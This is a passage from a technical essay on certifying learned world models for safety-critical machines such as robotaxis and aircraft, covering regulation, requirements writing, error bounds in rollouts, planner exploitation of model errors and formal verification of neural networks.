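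In the United States, by contrast, the maker certifies that its vehicle meets the federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Inside Global Tech noted that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026. NHTSA has since begun to update its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027. A maker can put a robotaxi with an ASIL D world model on the road in a state that allows it, although Europe's aviation authority would refuse a learned component of comparable importance in an aircraft.

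Most makers of machinery for the EU market assess their own products and apply the CE mark. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the present directive on 20 January 2027, will require an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The wording does not make clear whether this includes a model with frozen weights, which learned its behaviour but no longer changes. The robot arm's maker should settle that with an assessment body before fixing the design, or keep the safety function out of the learned part.

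### No agreed evidence for the top grade

In comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), American carmakers' trade association, objects that the UN draft defines no measurable human driver to compare with and no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but an assessor would face the same problem. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to define a competent and careful driver, with no approach presumed better than another.

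The Alliance goes further and argues that rules about a maker's internal processes set no floor for safety and depend on the judgement of the people involved. Flight software is a counterexample, because its reviewers also use plenty of judgement, but DO-178C gives them a list of objectives, so an applicant and an authority can at least agree on what is missing.

Learned parts of vehicles have no such list. For conventional software, ISO 26262 recommends methods at each ASIL, including MC/DC at ASIL D, and developers can apply them to the program that runs the world model. For the learned weights, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the choice of methods to each project. The UN group has only started on the question. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 to work out whether systems that drive with a single AI model need their own requirements. The Netherlands suggested regulating AI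 through manufacturers' management processes rather than AI-specific product tests.

A list of objectives for learned models could leave the choice of methods open, as DO-178C does. This would address a reasonable argument for waiting, which is that a list written now might require makers to use methods that turn out not to work.

Grading by consequence applies easily to a learned world model because the grade depends on how much the machine can harm people, not on how developers wrote the software. The maker and an assessor could quickly agree that the robotaxi's model belongs at ASIL D. But no published standard specifies whether 10,000 recordings of pedestrians behind vans are enough for that grade, or how many fewer would be enough for ASIL B.

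## Writing requirements for behaviour that was learned from data

Under DO-178C, engineers check the design, the code and the tests against written requirements. If the robotaxi's maker cannot write any for the world model, its engineers cannot do these checks. They also cannot decide how many recordings of pedestrians behind vans are enough until they decide what the model must do when a pedestrian walks behind one.

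### An altitude and a pedestrian

Flight requirements are not easy to write either. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (Brat, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) describes several person-months of work at NASA on the autopilot of a simulated twin-engine airliner. The autopilot had no written requirements, so the team started with 88 general ones and used Boeing 737 training manuals to turn them into 20 properties of the guidance system. One property called for the aircraft to climb at a set rate, limited by engine performance. If the set rate was too high for the engines, this could mean either that the aircraft should climb as fast as they allowed or that it did not have to obey the command at all. The team settled the question with its aerospace expert.

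Most of the properties became conditions that software can check. For example, once altitude control is on and the aircraft is within 250 feet of the commanded altitude, it must stay within that range. Each part of this condition corresponds to a signal in the autopilot, so the condition is either true or false at any moment.

No expert can settle the meaning of "predict what pedestrians will do" in the same way, because a pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait, and a good prediction has to allow for both. The maker could require that, of all the pedestrians to whom the model gives a 2% chance of stepping out within three seconds, about 2% do so. Testers can check this, but if one pedestrian in 50 steps out, a model that gives everybody a 2% chance will pass, even though it doesn't distinguish a child chasing a ball from a man waiting for a bus.

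*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which goes through ISO 26262 clause by clause, shows that even "pedestrian" is hard to define. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is very likely a pedestrian, but that definition excludes a person in a wheelchair. "Less than eight feet tall" includes the wheelchair user, but it also includes litter bins. Engineers would then have to define "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixels, which is no easier. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls this the problem of specifiability and points out that developers often use machine learning for tasks that are inherently hard to specify. Better requirements writers would therefore not solve the problem.

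### What the maker can write down

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes that, before any training begins, engineers identify the safety requirements they can completely specify and program those instead. They can completely specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" but not "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". Sometimes the stricter requirement can replace the vaguer one, since a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. For the robotaxi, this is a reason to calculate its own braking distance outside the learned model, using its speed and a cautious assumption about grip, which would have prevented the error on wet leaves. The same step does not help with a person who is still on the pavement and not yet an obstacle.

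For the rest, the maker can write a partial specification, which sets a constraint that every output must meet but doesn't specify the exact output. The robotaxi figures here are invented.

| Subject | Example requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | City streets, up to 50 km/h, no snow or standing water | Which scenes occur on those streets |
| Inputs and outputs | A position in metres for every road user within 60 metres | What else in the latent state affects the scores |
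| Response time | All 64 rollouts within 60 milliseconds | Whether the predictions are any good |
| Physical limits | No pedestrian faster than 12 metres a second, no overlapping solid objects | Which of the possible movements will happen |
| Accuracy on named quantities | A visible car's position within 50 cm after one second, in 99% of cases | The other 1% |
| Behaviour outside the domain | A warning within half a second of reaching a flooded street | How the model recognises a flood |

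The physical limits are more useful than they seem because they apply to every possible input, not only to recorded ones. The parked cars that vanish from generated videos violate an obvious physical limit. Engineers can also specify how the output should change when the input does. Darkening a camera image should not move anybody in the predicted scene, and shifting the whole scene a metre to the left should shift the prediction by the same amount. Some plausible rules of this type are wrong. For example, a mirror image of a street should not give a mirrored prediction, because traffic keeps to one side.

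*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is the most complete worked example. It is a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. The system's learned component may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and must place them within 50 cm of their true position. In 99% of sequences of five images, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. This last requirement is stricter than the 7% limit, because a component that missed 7% of pedestrians would meet it in only about 96% of sequences if its misses were independent, and in fewer if they came in runs. The requirement partly fixes the weakness in Hawkins's stop-sign example, where a network could miss the same sign in every frame.

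SMIRK's developers could write such a full set of requirements partly because they limited the domain to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The pedestrian is either still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h, so predicting their movement takes only one multiplication.

### The data set as the requirement

Many engineers would say that the recordings already supply the requirement, which is that the model must predict what happened next. This view has some merit. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* notes that the choice of data largely determines what a learned component does. A team can also store, version and inspect a data set. For a world model, the recording also shows what the correct prediction was. Bad driving in the data is not a defect for a world model, because it should predict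 that people who speed will speed, whereas a system that learns to drive by copying them will speed itself.

A data set used as a requirement doesn't specify what should happen in cases that fall between its examples. Two networks can fit every recording equally well and still make different predictions the next time a child walks behind a van. Each recording also shows only one of the things that could have happened.

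*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* suggests a better safety requirement, which combines the strongest partial specification of behaviour that engineers can write with a specification of the data set. The data set must then meet its own requirements. SMIRK has 20 data requirements, grouped under four qualities: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For instance, the images must show crossing pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and some of those pedestrians must be partly hidden.

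Completeness is the hardest of the four to apply to a city. SMIRK's data must include every type of pedestrian in the domain. Its developers could check this against the simulator's catalogue of figures, in which all the children are boys and all the road workers are men, but a real street has no such catalogue. Kaakai and Adibhatla (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, propose that aviation engineers define the domain through explicit parameters. The engineers would then sort the data a component can encounter in operation into categories and derive its requirements from them. Kaakai and Adibhatla contrast this with the practice of listing scenarios for road vehicles.

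Parameters at least define completeness in a way an assessor can check. Suppose the robotaxi's maker describes a scene with ten parameters, such as light, rain and the type of parked vehicle, and gives each one five values. That makes about 9.8 million combinations, too many to record. But there are only 1,125 pairs of values and 15,000 triples, and the maker could promise a minimum number of recordings for each. The recordings would then be complete up to triples, but only for the parameters the maker had named.

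Traceability reveals less about a learned model than about code. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* includes a matrix that links 10 of the 12 requirements on the learned component to 19 of the 20 on its data. A gap in such a matrix can show that no data supports a requirement, but the matrix cannot expose unintended behaviour the way that tracing code back to its requirements does under DO-178C. If the robotaxi's model has learned that lanes beside white vans are usually empty, the matrix will not reveal it.

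### Dividing an accuracy requirement among 30 steps

System engineers normally start from what the whole vehicle must achieve and work out what each part must contribute. Hawkins could do this for stop signs because the network processes each frame independently. In a rollout, each prediction starts from the previous one, which makes it much harder to work out what each part must contribute.

Suppose the robotaxi's safety engineers decide that a pedestrian's predicted position may be wrong by at most 50 cm at the end of a three-second rollout. As in the earlier calculation, each step stretches the existing error by a factor of at most L and adds a new error of at most e. After H steps, a rollout that began without error is therefore wrong by at most

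e (Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply e·H when L is 1. With e = 1 cm, L = 1.1 and H = 30, the bound is about 1.6 metres, enough to move a pedestrian from the pavement into the lane.

| Stretching factor L | Bound after 30 steps if e is 1 cm | Largest e that keeps the bound at 50 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 30 cm | 17 mm |
| 1.05 | 66 cm | 7.5 mm |
| 1.10 | 1.6 m | 3.0 mm |
| 1.20 | 11.8 m | 0.4 mm |

So the requirement for one step depends heavily on L, a property of a network that nobody has trained yet. The value of L also has to hold in every scene. When a driver is deciding whether a gap is just large enough to turn into, a difference of a few centimetres determines whether the car is in the junction or still waiting three seconds later. No modest value of L describes such a large change. The new error e has to be a worst case too, which an average over test recordings does not give. A limit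 of 3 millimetres is pointless if the recorded positions are themselves wrong by a few centimetres.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic because errors partly cancel, so a model that exceeds the 3-millimetre limit may still predict well enough. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reports that errors grow faster than linearly with the horizon, as predicted states drift away from the training data. Values of e and L that engineers measured on recorded scenes may therefore no longer apply by step 20.

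A requirement for the whole rollout makes more sense, with separate error limits at, say, steps 1, 10 and 30. Developers can train for this directly. *Back on Track* (2026) trains a model for robots on its own predictions, first over one step and eventually over 16. A limit at step 30 needs no estimate of L, but it still covers only the average or typical error over recorded manoeuvres, and the manoeuvres the planner chooses are not typical.

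### Plans that depend on the model's mistakes

Suppose all 64 of the robotaxi's candidate manoeuvres are equally good, and the model's scoring errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The highest-scoring candidate will be overrated by about 2.3 standard deviations, or about 3.2 if there are 1,024 candidates. Real errors are less independent, which reduces the effect, but an assessor who looks only at the average error would miss it.

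The effect is worse when a planner searches freely for the best action, because the search can move towards situations that the training data never covered. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares these situations with inputs constructed to fool image classifiers, and *SAFER* (2026) describes the same problem in driving. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls the planner an "adversarial consumer" of its own model.

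*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) found that some plans earned less reward than the learned model predicted, especially near abrupt changes such as an impact. Combining several models did not prevent this. A model's mean squared error was not enough to predict how well it would work for planning.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had to move a cube. The developers trained the arm's planner on a frozen world model. In that model, a gripper that missed the cube still picked it up, so the planner produced grasps that missed. They then collected the failures, retrained the world model on them and retrained the planner. This raised the success rate, but the developers still could not say when the problem would return. On the harder version of the task, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and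 from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. On the easier version, it rose from 92.7% to 95.0% and from 85.3% to 93.3%, respectively.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), which compares planners that follow the slope of the model's predictions with planners that only sample. Planners that follow the slope might be expected to exploit the model's errors more. All the planners overestimated their total reward by similar amounts, 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. Much of this was expected because the training method was designed to produce high estimates of long-term reward, so an overestimate does not prove exploitation. The paper found no evidence that adding slope information to a sampling planner made exploitation worse.

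The model needs to put the candidates in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it rates one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another that is actually better. The paper proves that if policies can vary continuously, every model puts at least one pair in the wrong order unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The proof does not cover the robotaxi's 64 candidates because they are a finite set, but nobody has found general conditions that rule out such errors in finite sets.

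The paper also shows how accurate a model must be to rule out large reversals. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the model's next-step probabilities and the true ones. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no reversal can exceed ε on both sides as long as the effective planning horizon is at most

H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

With an effective horizon of 30 steps, a plan can earn at most 30. Tolerating reversals of up to 3 then requires δ to be no more than about 0.004. The model's probabilities would have to be correct to within 0.4 percentage points in every situation, including those it has never encountered. The bound describes the worst case and assumes a finite number of states, so a real model may do much better. But a guarantee based on prediction accuracy alone would be very hard to obtain.

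A requirement on the planner can address part of the problem. *Back on Track* limits the search to actions close to those in the collected data, which reduces exploitation of the world model's errors but doesn't eliminate it. *CriticJEPA* uses the world model mainly to evaluate proposals generated outside it. The robotaxi's design is already similar, and its maker could add a testable rule that the planner may not propose manoeuvres that are, by a stated measure, unlike any in the training data.

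### Latent states with assigned meaning

Most of the requirements in the robotaxi's table need a position or a speed to refer to, and a latent state usually contains neither in readable form. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, want developers to build the meaning in. In their definition, there must be a mapping v from the latent state z to the physical variables such that

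v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z))

Engineers could write requirements in metres and seconds for any step of a rollout if the world model met one condition. Predicting in the latent space and then reading off the physical variables would have to give the same result as reading them off first and then applying the true physics.

Peper and colleagues tested four ideas on two simple simulations, a cart that balances a pole and a spacecraft that lands on the Moon. Only the first few of the 64 numbers in the latent state had assigned meanings. Prediction errors fell when the developers gave the physical variables their own encoder, when they trained the latent state to shift as the object shifted, and when they supplied even partial physical labels. The fourth idea was to split the decoder into three smaller ones that would be easier to verify. This cut the number of parameters by 28% for the cart and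 78% for the spacecraft, but raised the average image error by 81% and 63%. The paper describes the quality as comparable, which understates the increase in error.

The cart has four physical variables and the spacecraft eight. The definition requires the smallest set of variables that fully describes the surroundings. Nobody can list that set for a street, because it would have to include what each pedestrian intends to do. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) eases the labelling problem by using approximate labels, and one of its three test cases is DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car, which is still a much simpler case than driving in a city.

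In the driving example that Peper and colleagues give, one part of the latent state describes the car and its environment, another describes how road users move relative to each other, and a third holds other useful information that has no assigned meaning. If the robotaxi's scorer reads the third part, a model can satisfy every requirement on the named variables and still lead to bad choices because of the unnamed ones. The maker could prevent the scorer from reading that part, and a reviewer could confirm this from the network's design, but the scorer would lose any useful information there. A model that predicts objects or occupied space is a less ambitious alternative, though Wang and colleagues warn that such models can miss rare or hidden objects.

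### Requirements on decisions

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that a world model should preserve any possible future that could change the machine's action, even an unlikely one. To test whether a possible future matters, an engineer removes it from the model's predictions, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the ranking of actions changes.

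The example of the child behind the van shows how this could produce a numerical requirement. Suppose keeping to 50 km/h scores 10 if the lane is clear and −1,000 if a child runs out, while slowing down scores 8 either way. If the model gives the child a 2% chance of appearing, keeping speed scores −10.2 on average, so the car slows down. If the engineer removes the child and adds the 2% to the clear lane, keeping speed scores 10, so the car does not slow down. The decision changes at a probability of about 0.2%. A model that estimates 0.1% when the true probability is 0.3% is only slightly inaccurate by ordinary measures, but its error makes the car keep its speed when it should slow down. The model must therefore give the child a probability of at least 0.2% whenever a van hides that part of the kerb and the true probability is higher than that.

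Ma and colleagues point out that the test depends on where the removed probability goes, so the requirement must state that too. They suggest measures such as the share of critical futures that the model includes, but report no experiments. An assessor still faces two problems. First, somebody has to list the critical futures, because removing a future tests only those the model already contains. Second, recordings show only what followed the manoeuvre the car carried out, not what would have followed the other 63. A requirement to rank all 64 manoeuvres correctly therefore needs evidence from simulation or controlled trials, or an argument about cause and effect.

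Even so, this is the most useful of the proposals for the robotaxi because it ties the accuracy of a prediction to the harm an error could do. The 0.2% threshold depends on the severity assigned to a collision and to a delay, and safety engineers and an authority can debate those choices openly.

### Safety rules for the whole vehicle

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers back an AI system with a quantitative guarantee, based on a written safety specification, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that shows how far the system meets the specification in that model. The "world model" can be any mathematical description of the world, including one that engineers write by hand. The paper ranks a trained black-box simulator at 1 on a scale from 0 to 5. The robotaxi's learned model would therefore be a poor basis for the guarantee,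 and the maker would need a second model that people can audit.

Their specification for a self-driving car is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, plus a smaller core set that a backup system follows outside the planned conditions. The rules apply to the whole car, so engineers can require it to keep a certain distance from people even if they cannot define a pedestrian or specify what a correct detection is.

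The audited model still has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the car to be safe for all of them. The safety requirement then depends on which behaviours the set includes. Suppose a pedestrian two metres from the car's path may run at up to 15 km/h in any direction, and the car must be able to stop before the pedestrian can reach that path. If the car takes a fifth of a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s², it can pass at no more than about 7 km/h. If the set excludes sudden sprints, the car can drive at a normal speed, but the guarantee does not cover a child who sprints into its path.

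The guarantee also weakens as the plan gets longer. If the audited model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 30 steps and an ε of one in a thousand, the bound is 97%.

If a rule refers to the model's own output, such as "keep the predicted risk of collision below one in a million", the planner will tend to pick manoeuvres whose risk the model underestimates. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about any proxy for harm that becomes a target. Rules are safer when they refer to things the car can measure, such as how far it can see. For example, "always be able to stop within the distance that is visibly clear" would limit the robotaxi to about 28 km/h where a child could appear six metres ahead, whatever the world model predicts about the child.

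## Verifying the trained model

Once the robotaxi's maker has written what requirements it can and frozen the trained weights, someone has to check the model against those requirements. Verification accounts for 43 of DO-178C's 71 objectives at Level A. The standard's reviews, requirements-based tests and coverage measurements still work on the program that runs the network. To check what the network has learned, engineers need statistics, searches for inputs that make it fail and, for small enough problems, mathematical proof.

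### Full coverage from one test

The program that runs a network is short and repetitive. For each neuron, it multiplies the inputs by weights and adds the results. In a common type of neuron, the ReLU, it then replaces a negative total with zero. A reviewer can compare those few lines with a low-level requirement, as with the spoiler function. Timing is often easier to establish than in ordinary flight software, because most networks do the same amount of arithmetic whatever the input. But the maker needs the source code, and some popular libraries for running networks on graphics processors come without it.

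Structural coverage also works, but it is far too easy to achieve. Take a network of two neurons that predicts how many metres a car needs to stop on a dry road from a speed of v metres a second:

d = 0.5 × max(0, v) + 1.0 × max(0, v − 7)

For a car that brakes at 7 m/s², the correct braking distance from speed v is v²/14. The network's predictions are exact at 0, 7 and 14 m/s and less than a metre too long in between. If the training data contained few fast drives and training produced a weight of 0.1 instead of 1.0, the network would predict 7.7 metres from 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), when the car needs 14 metres.

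A single test at 5 m/s covers the program completely. At that speed, the first neuron's total is positive and the second's is negative. Because the program uses the same lines for both neurons, the test executes every statement and takes the only decision both ways. That decision has one condition, so the test also achieves MC/DC. Both networks output 2.5 metres, which is within a metre of the correct 1.8, so the faulty network passes.

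"DeepXplore", a 2017 paper on a testing tool of the same name, proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. Its measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold. A second test at 8 m/s activates both neurons and brings coverage to 100%. The correct answer is 4.6 metres. The sound network predicts 5.0 and the faulty one 4.1, so both pass again. Later measures, including an adaptation of MC/DC to neurons, are based on combinations of active and inactive neurons. The two tests already cover both combinations that a moving car can produce in this network, without revealing the fault. A network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

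In the 2020 paper *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests that raised neuron coverage and found that these tests detected fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured certain outputs. The EASA objectives and FAA properties that Bezzecchi and colleagues list include no measure of this kind. Unlike an unexecuted branch in flight code, an inactive neuron does not lead reviewers to code that a programmer wrote without a requirement.

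### Tests on held-out data, region by region

Tests on recordings that the developers kept out of training do provide evidence about the learned function, but an overall score can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose the robotaxi's model loses a pedestrian in 200 of 10,000 held-out recordings, or 2%. Those losses could include 48 in 9,600 recordings of ordinary scenes (0.5%) and 152 in 400 recordings of rain at dusk (38%).

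The maker should therefore set a limit for each region of the operational design domain. The ten scene parameters suggested earlier, with five values each, give 1,125 pairs of values, such as "dusk" with "rain". If 300 independent recordings of a pair show no loss, the loss rate for that pair is below 1% with 95% confidence. Each recording counts towards 45 pairs, one for every combination of two parameters, so 7,500 perfectly balanced recordings would be enough for all 1,125 pairs. A limit of one loss in 10,000 would require 750,000 recordings.

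Real recordings are never that balanced, and some weak regions will pass by chance. If the true loss rate were 1% for every pair, about 55 of the 1,125 pairs would still show no loss in 300 recordings each. The maker can reduce this number with more recordings, or with a fresh set for the regions that matter most.

A theoretical bound on generalisation looks like a way to avoid so much testing. To meet EASA's request for a quantified bound, Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine tests with theory, such as measures of a model's complexity. One standard bound is

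error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

where N is the number of different networks that training could have produced, n is the number of independent recordings and δ is the chance that the bound fails. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. With a million recordings, the added term is 3.3. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless. Bringing the term down to one percentage point would take about 110 billion recordings.

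A held-out test avoids the problem because the developers freeze the network before they see the result, so N is 1. About 15,000 recordings then give the same one-point margin at 95% confidence. Researchers have found tighter theoretical bounds, but for a safety case the held-out test is simpler and usually stronger. Both approaches assume that new scenes come from the same mix as the recorded ones, and a planner breaks that assumption when it favors actions whose outcomes the model overestimates.

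### Searching for inputs that do damage

For a camera, the abnormal inputs in a robustness test include noise, glare, dirt on the lens and missing frames. Engineers can also use the network's gradient to search for the small input change that increases its error most, as Parmar did with the toy network.

A failed search for counterexamples is weak evidence that a network has the required property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between tools that try to prove or refute stated properties of networks. One deliberately simple entry, which combined a standard search of this type with basic bounds, refuted 1,007 properties in the main track, while the winner refuted 1,182. An assessor who relied on the simple search alone would have missed many violations. One set of problems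 in the contest contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual searches.

### How engineers proved properties of ACAS Xu

A proof covers every input in a range, including those that nobody recorded. Suppose the two-neuron network is required to predict a stopping distance of at least 10 metres from any speed between 12 and 14 m/s. In that range the first neuron outputs at least 12 and the second at least 5, so the correct network's prediction is at least 0.5 × 12 + 1.0 × 5, or 11 metres. The faulty network predicts at most 0.5 × 14 + 0.1 × 7, or 7.7 metres, so it fails at every speed in the range. This calculation finds the fault that full coverage missed, provided that somebody wrote the requirement.

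In larger networks, such ranges soon become too wide because simple interval arithmetic doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs. If x lies between 12 and 14, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. Better tools track how each neuron depends on the inputs. When the result is still too wide, they split the input range into smaller pieces or treat "neuron active" and "neuron inactive" as separate cases.

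The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had computed a 2-gigabyte (approximate size) table of scores for each possible advisory, and researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and its five outputs are scores for the advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

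In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a program called Reluplex. One property they checked was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. If engineers fix every neuron as active or inactive, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which the simplex method can handle. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try, so Reluplex let some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule and repaired them as it searched. It split a neuron into two cases only when the repairs kept failing.

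According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Their contest still uses the same ten properties. Across the 45 networks, this gives 186 checks, each with a time limit of about two minutes.

The task suited proof because it has only five inputs, all in physical units, so engineers could state a meaningful range for each. They could also compare the networks' scores with the intended scores, which the table gives at each of its grid points. The robotaxi's world model has neither advantage, because it takes in camera images and there is no table of what pedestrians will do.

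### What the tools handle now

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 main sets. These examples from 2026 show the range:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller with learned dynamics | 275 | 6 | The controller is stable within a region |
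| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advisory is sensible over a range of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if pixels change by up to 1/255 |
| Indoor object recogniser | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | The label stays the same if the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm |
| Generator of road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The car in the image is at about the requested distance |
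| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. This rate doesn't generalise to other networks, because the entrants chose the problems by vote and the proposers adapted many of them to suit the tools, for example by making the vision transformers unusually shallow. Still, the table shows that the number of parameters is no longer the main limit. Tools can analyse a very large network if the question is narrow enough, but a result that covers only a hundredth of a millimetre of camera movement is of little use for a car.

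Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One of the contest's examples, listed by Ladner and colleagues, is an image classifier that labels 83.5% of test images correctly. The winner's software could prove, for 66.0% of the test images, that the label was correct and would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 2/255.

The contest's new format for properties can refer to the same network more than once, which matters for planning because engineers can now write properties that compare two predictions. For the robotaxi, one such property might be that moving a pedestrian closer to the car's path never improves a manoeuvre's score.

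The proofs also need checking. DO-333, DO-178C's supplement on formal methods, allows a proof to replace some tests if the applicant shows that the method never reports a false property as true. In the contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but a vehicle's computer rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues warn that results in borderline cases can change depending on the software that runs the network, so a proof for the robotaxi would need some margin.

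### Deterministic World Models

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller*, verified complete control loops that contain a world model. At each step, a camera P turns the machine's state s into an image, a neural network C turns the image into an action, and equations of motion f give the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, C(P(sₜ)))

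Nobody has a formula for what the camera would show in a given state, so the team trained a small network to generate the image from the state and used it in place of the camera. Their world model does less than the robotaxi's because it predicts only the camera image, and written equations predict the motion.

Earlier researchers had used image generators that take random numbers as an extra input to make the images more varied. Unlike a latent state, these random latent variables hold no summary of the scene. A proof must cover every value they could take, but they have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what range is realistic. Even when the random numbers varied only from −0.1 to 0.1, a generator could draw a pendulum in several places for almost the same physical position. These errors grew from step to step until the analysis could no longer separate safe starting states from unsafe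 ones.

Geng and colleagues removed the random inputs, so each state produces only one image. Their laboratory calls this a "currently unfashionable choice" in Safe Autonomous Systems' *New preprint* and admits that the images became slightly less accurate. The team trained each model on 10,000 pairs of states and images. Training penalised differences between the generated image and the camera image, especially in dark areas, where the important objects were. It also penalised differences between the controller's actions for the two images. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the image network has about 31,000 parameters and the controller about 37,000.

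The analysis starts from a small box of states, such as distances from 6.00 to 6.01 metres and speeds from 6.00 to 6.01 m/s. It describes the box as a "Star set":

s = c + Vq

Here c is the centre, the columns of V are directions, and q is a list of numbers that must satisfy linear limits. A layer that only multiplies and adds, turning s into As + b, maps the set exactly to one with centre Ac + b and directions AV. A ReLU bends the set, so the software encloses the result in a slightly larger one. The image network's final set contains every image the network can generate from the starting box. Applying the same procedure to the controller gives a range of actions, and another tool uses the equations of motion to find a box that contains every possible next state. The cycle then repeats. If the last box lies entirely within the goal, every start in the first box reaches the goal, at least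 in the model.

### Carrying the proof over to the camera

To extend this result to the system with the original camera, Geng and colleagues used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. They ran the two systems from the same random starting states and recorded, for each pair of runs, the largest gap between their states at any step. With k pairs, the bound Δ is the r-th smallest gap, where

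r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − p)⌉

and p is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The brackets mean rounding up. For 99 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, Δ is the 95th smallest gap. A new run from a random start then stays within Δ of its counterpart with a probability of at least 95%. The team enlarged the final box by Δ in every direction and checked again that it lay within the goal.

The study divided the starting states for each of four tasks into small cells. To estimate which cells were safe, it used 100 runs from each cell with the original camera.

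| Task | Goal | Cells | Δ | Safe cells proved in the model | Safe cells proved after adding Δ | Hours on 64 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | Pole within 12° of upright after 20 steps | 3,600 | 0.093 | 85% | 13% | 2.3 |
| Car in a valley | Car at the hilltop after 20 steps | 6,400 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% | 1.5 |
| Pendulum | Pendulum nearly upright after 20 steps | 5,000 | 0.049 | 93% | 65% | 3.5 |
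| Braking car | No collision after 10 steps | 1,600 | 0.007 | 97% | 97% | 13.5 |

The analysis never approved a cell in which one of the 100 sampled starts failed. The cart did badly after the statistical step because a balancing pole magnifies small errors, much as a stretching factor above 1 does in a rollout. Removing the random inputs helped most, reducing Δ for the cart from 1.472 to 0.111. The penalty on differing actions reduced it further to 0.093.

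With an earlier generator that had random inputs, the team could prove safety for only 76% of the safe cells on the cart and the pendulum. The comparison on the other two tasks is unreliable because the paper reports that the analysis with the earlier generator marked every cell unsafe, but the printed scores would mean that it marked every cell safe.

The 95% guarantee also applies only to starts drawn at random from the whole starting region, so the failures could all fall in a few cells. The team enlarged only the last box, so the guarantee covers where the machine ends up but not what happens on the way. That is enough for the braking car as long as it does not roll backwards, since the distance can then only shrink. Three of the tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated test problems, so their "real" camera images are computer renderings.

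Raising the confidence requires many more runs. Conformal prediction needs at least 19 pairs of runs for a 5% chance of failure and about a billion for a 10⁻⁹ chance.

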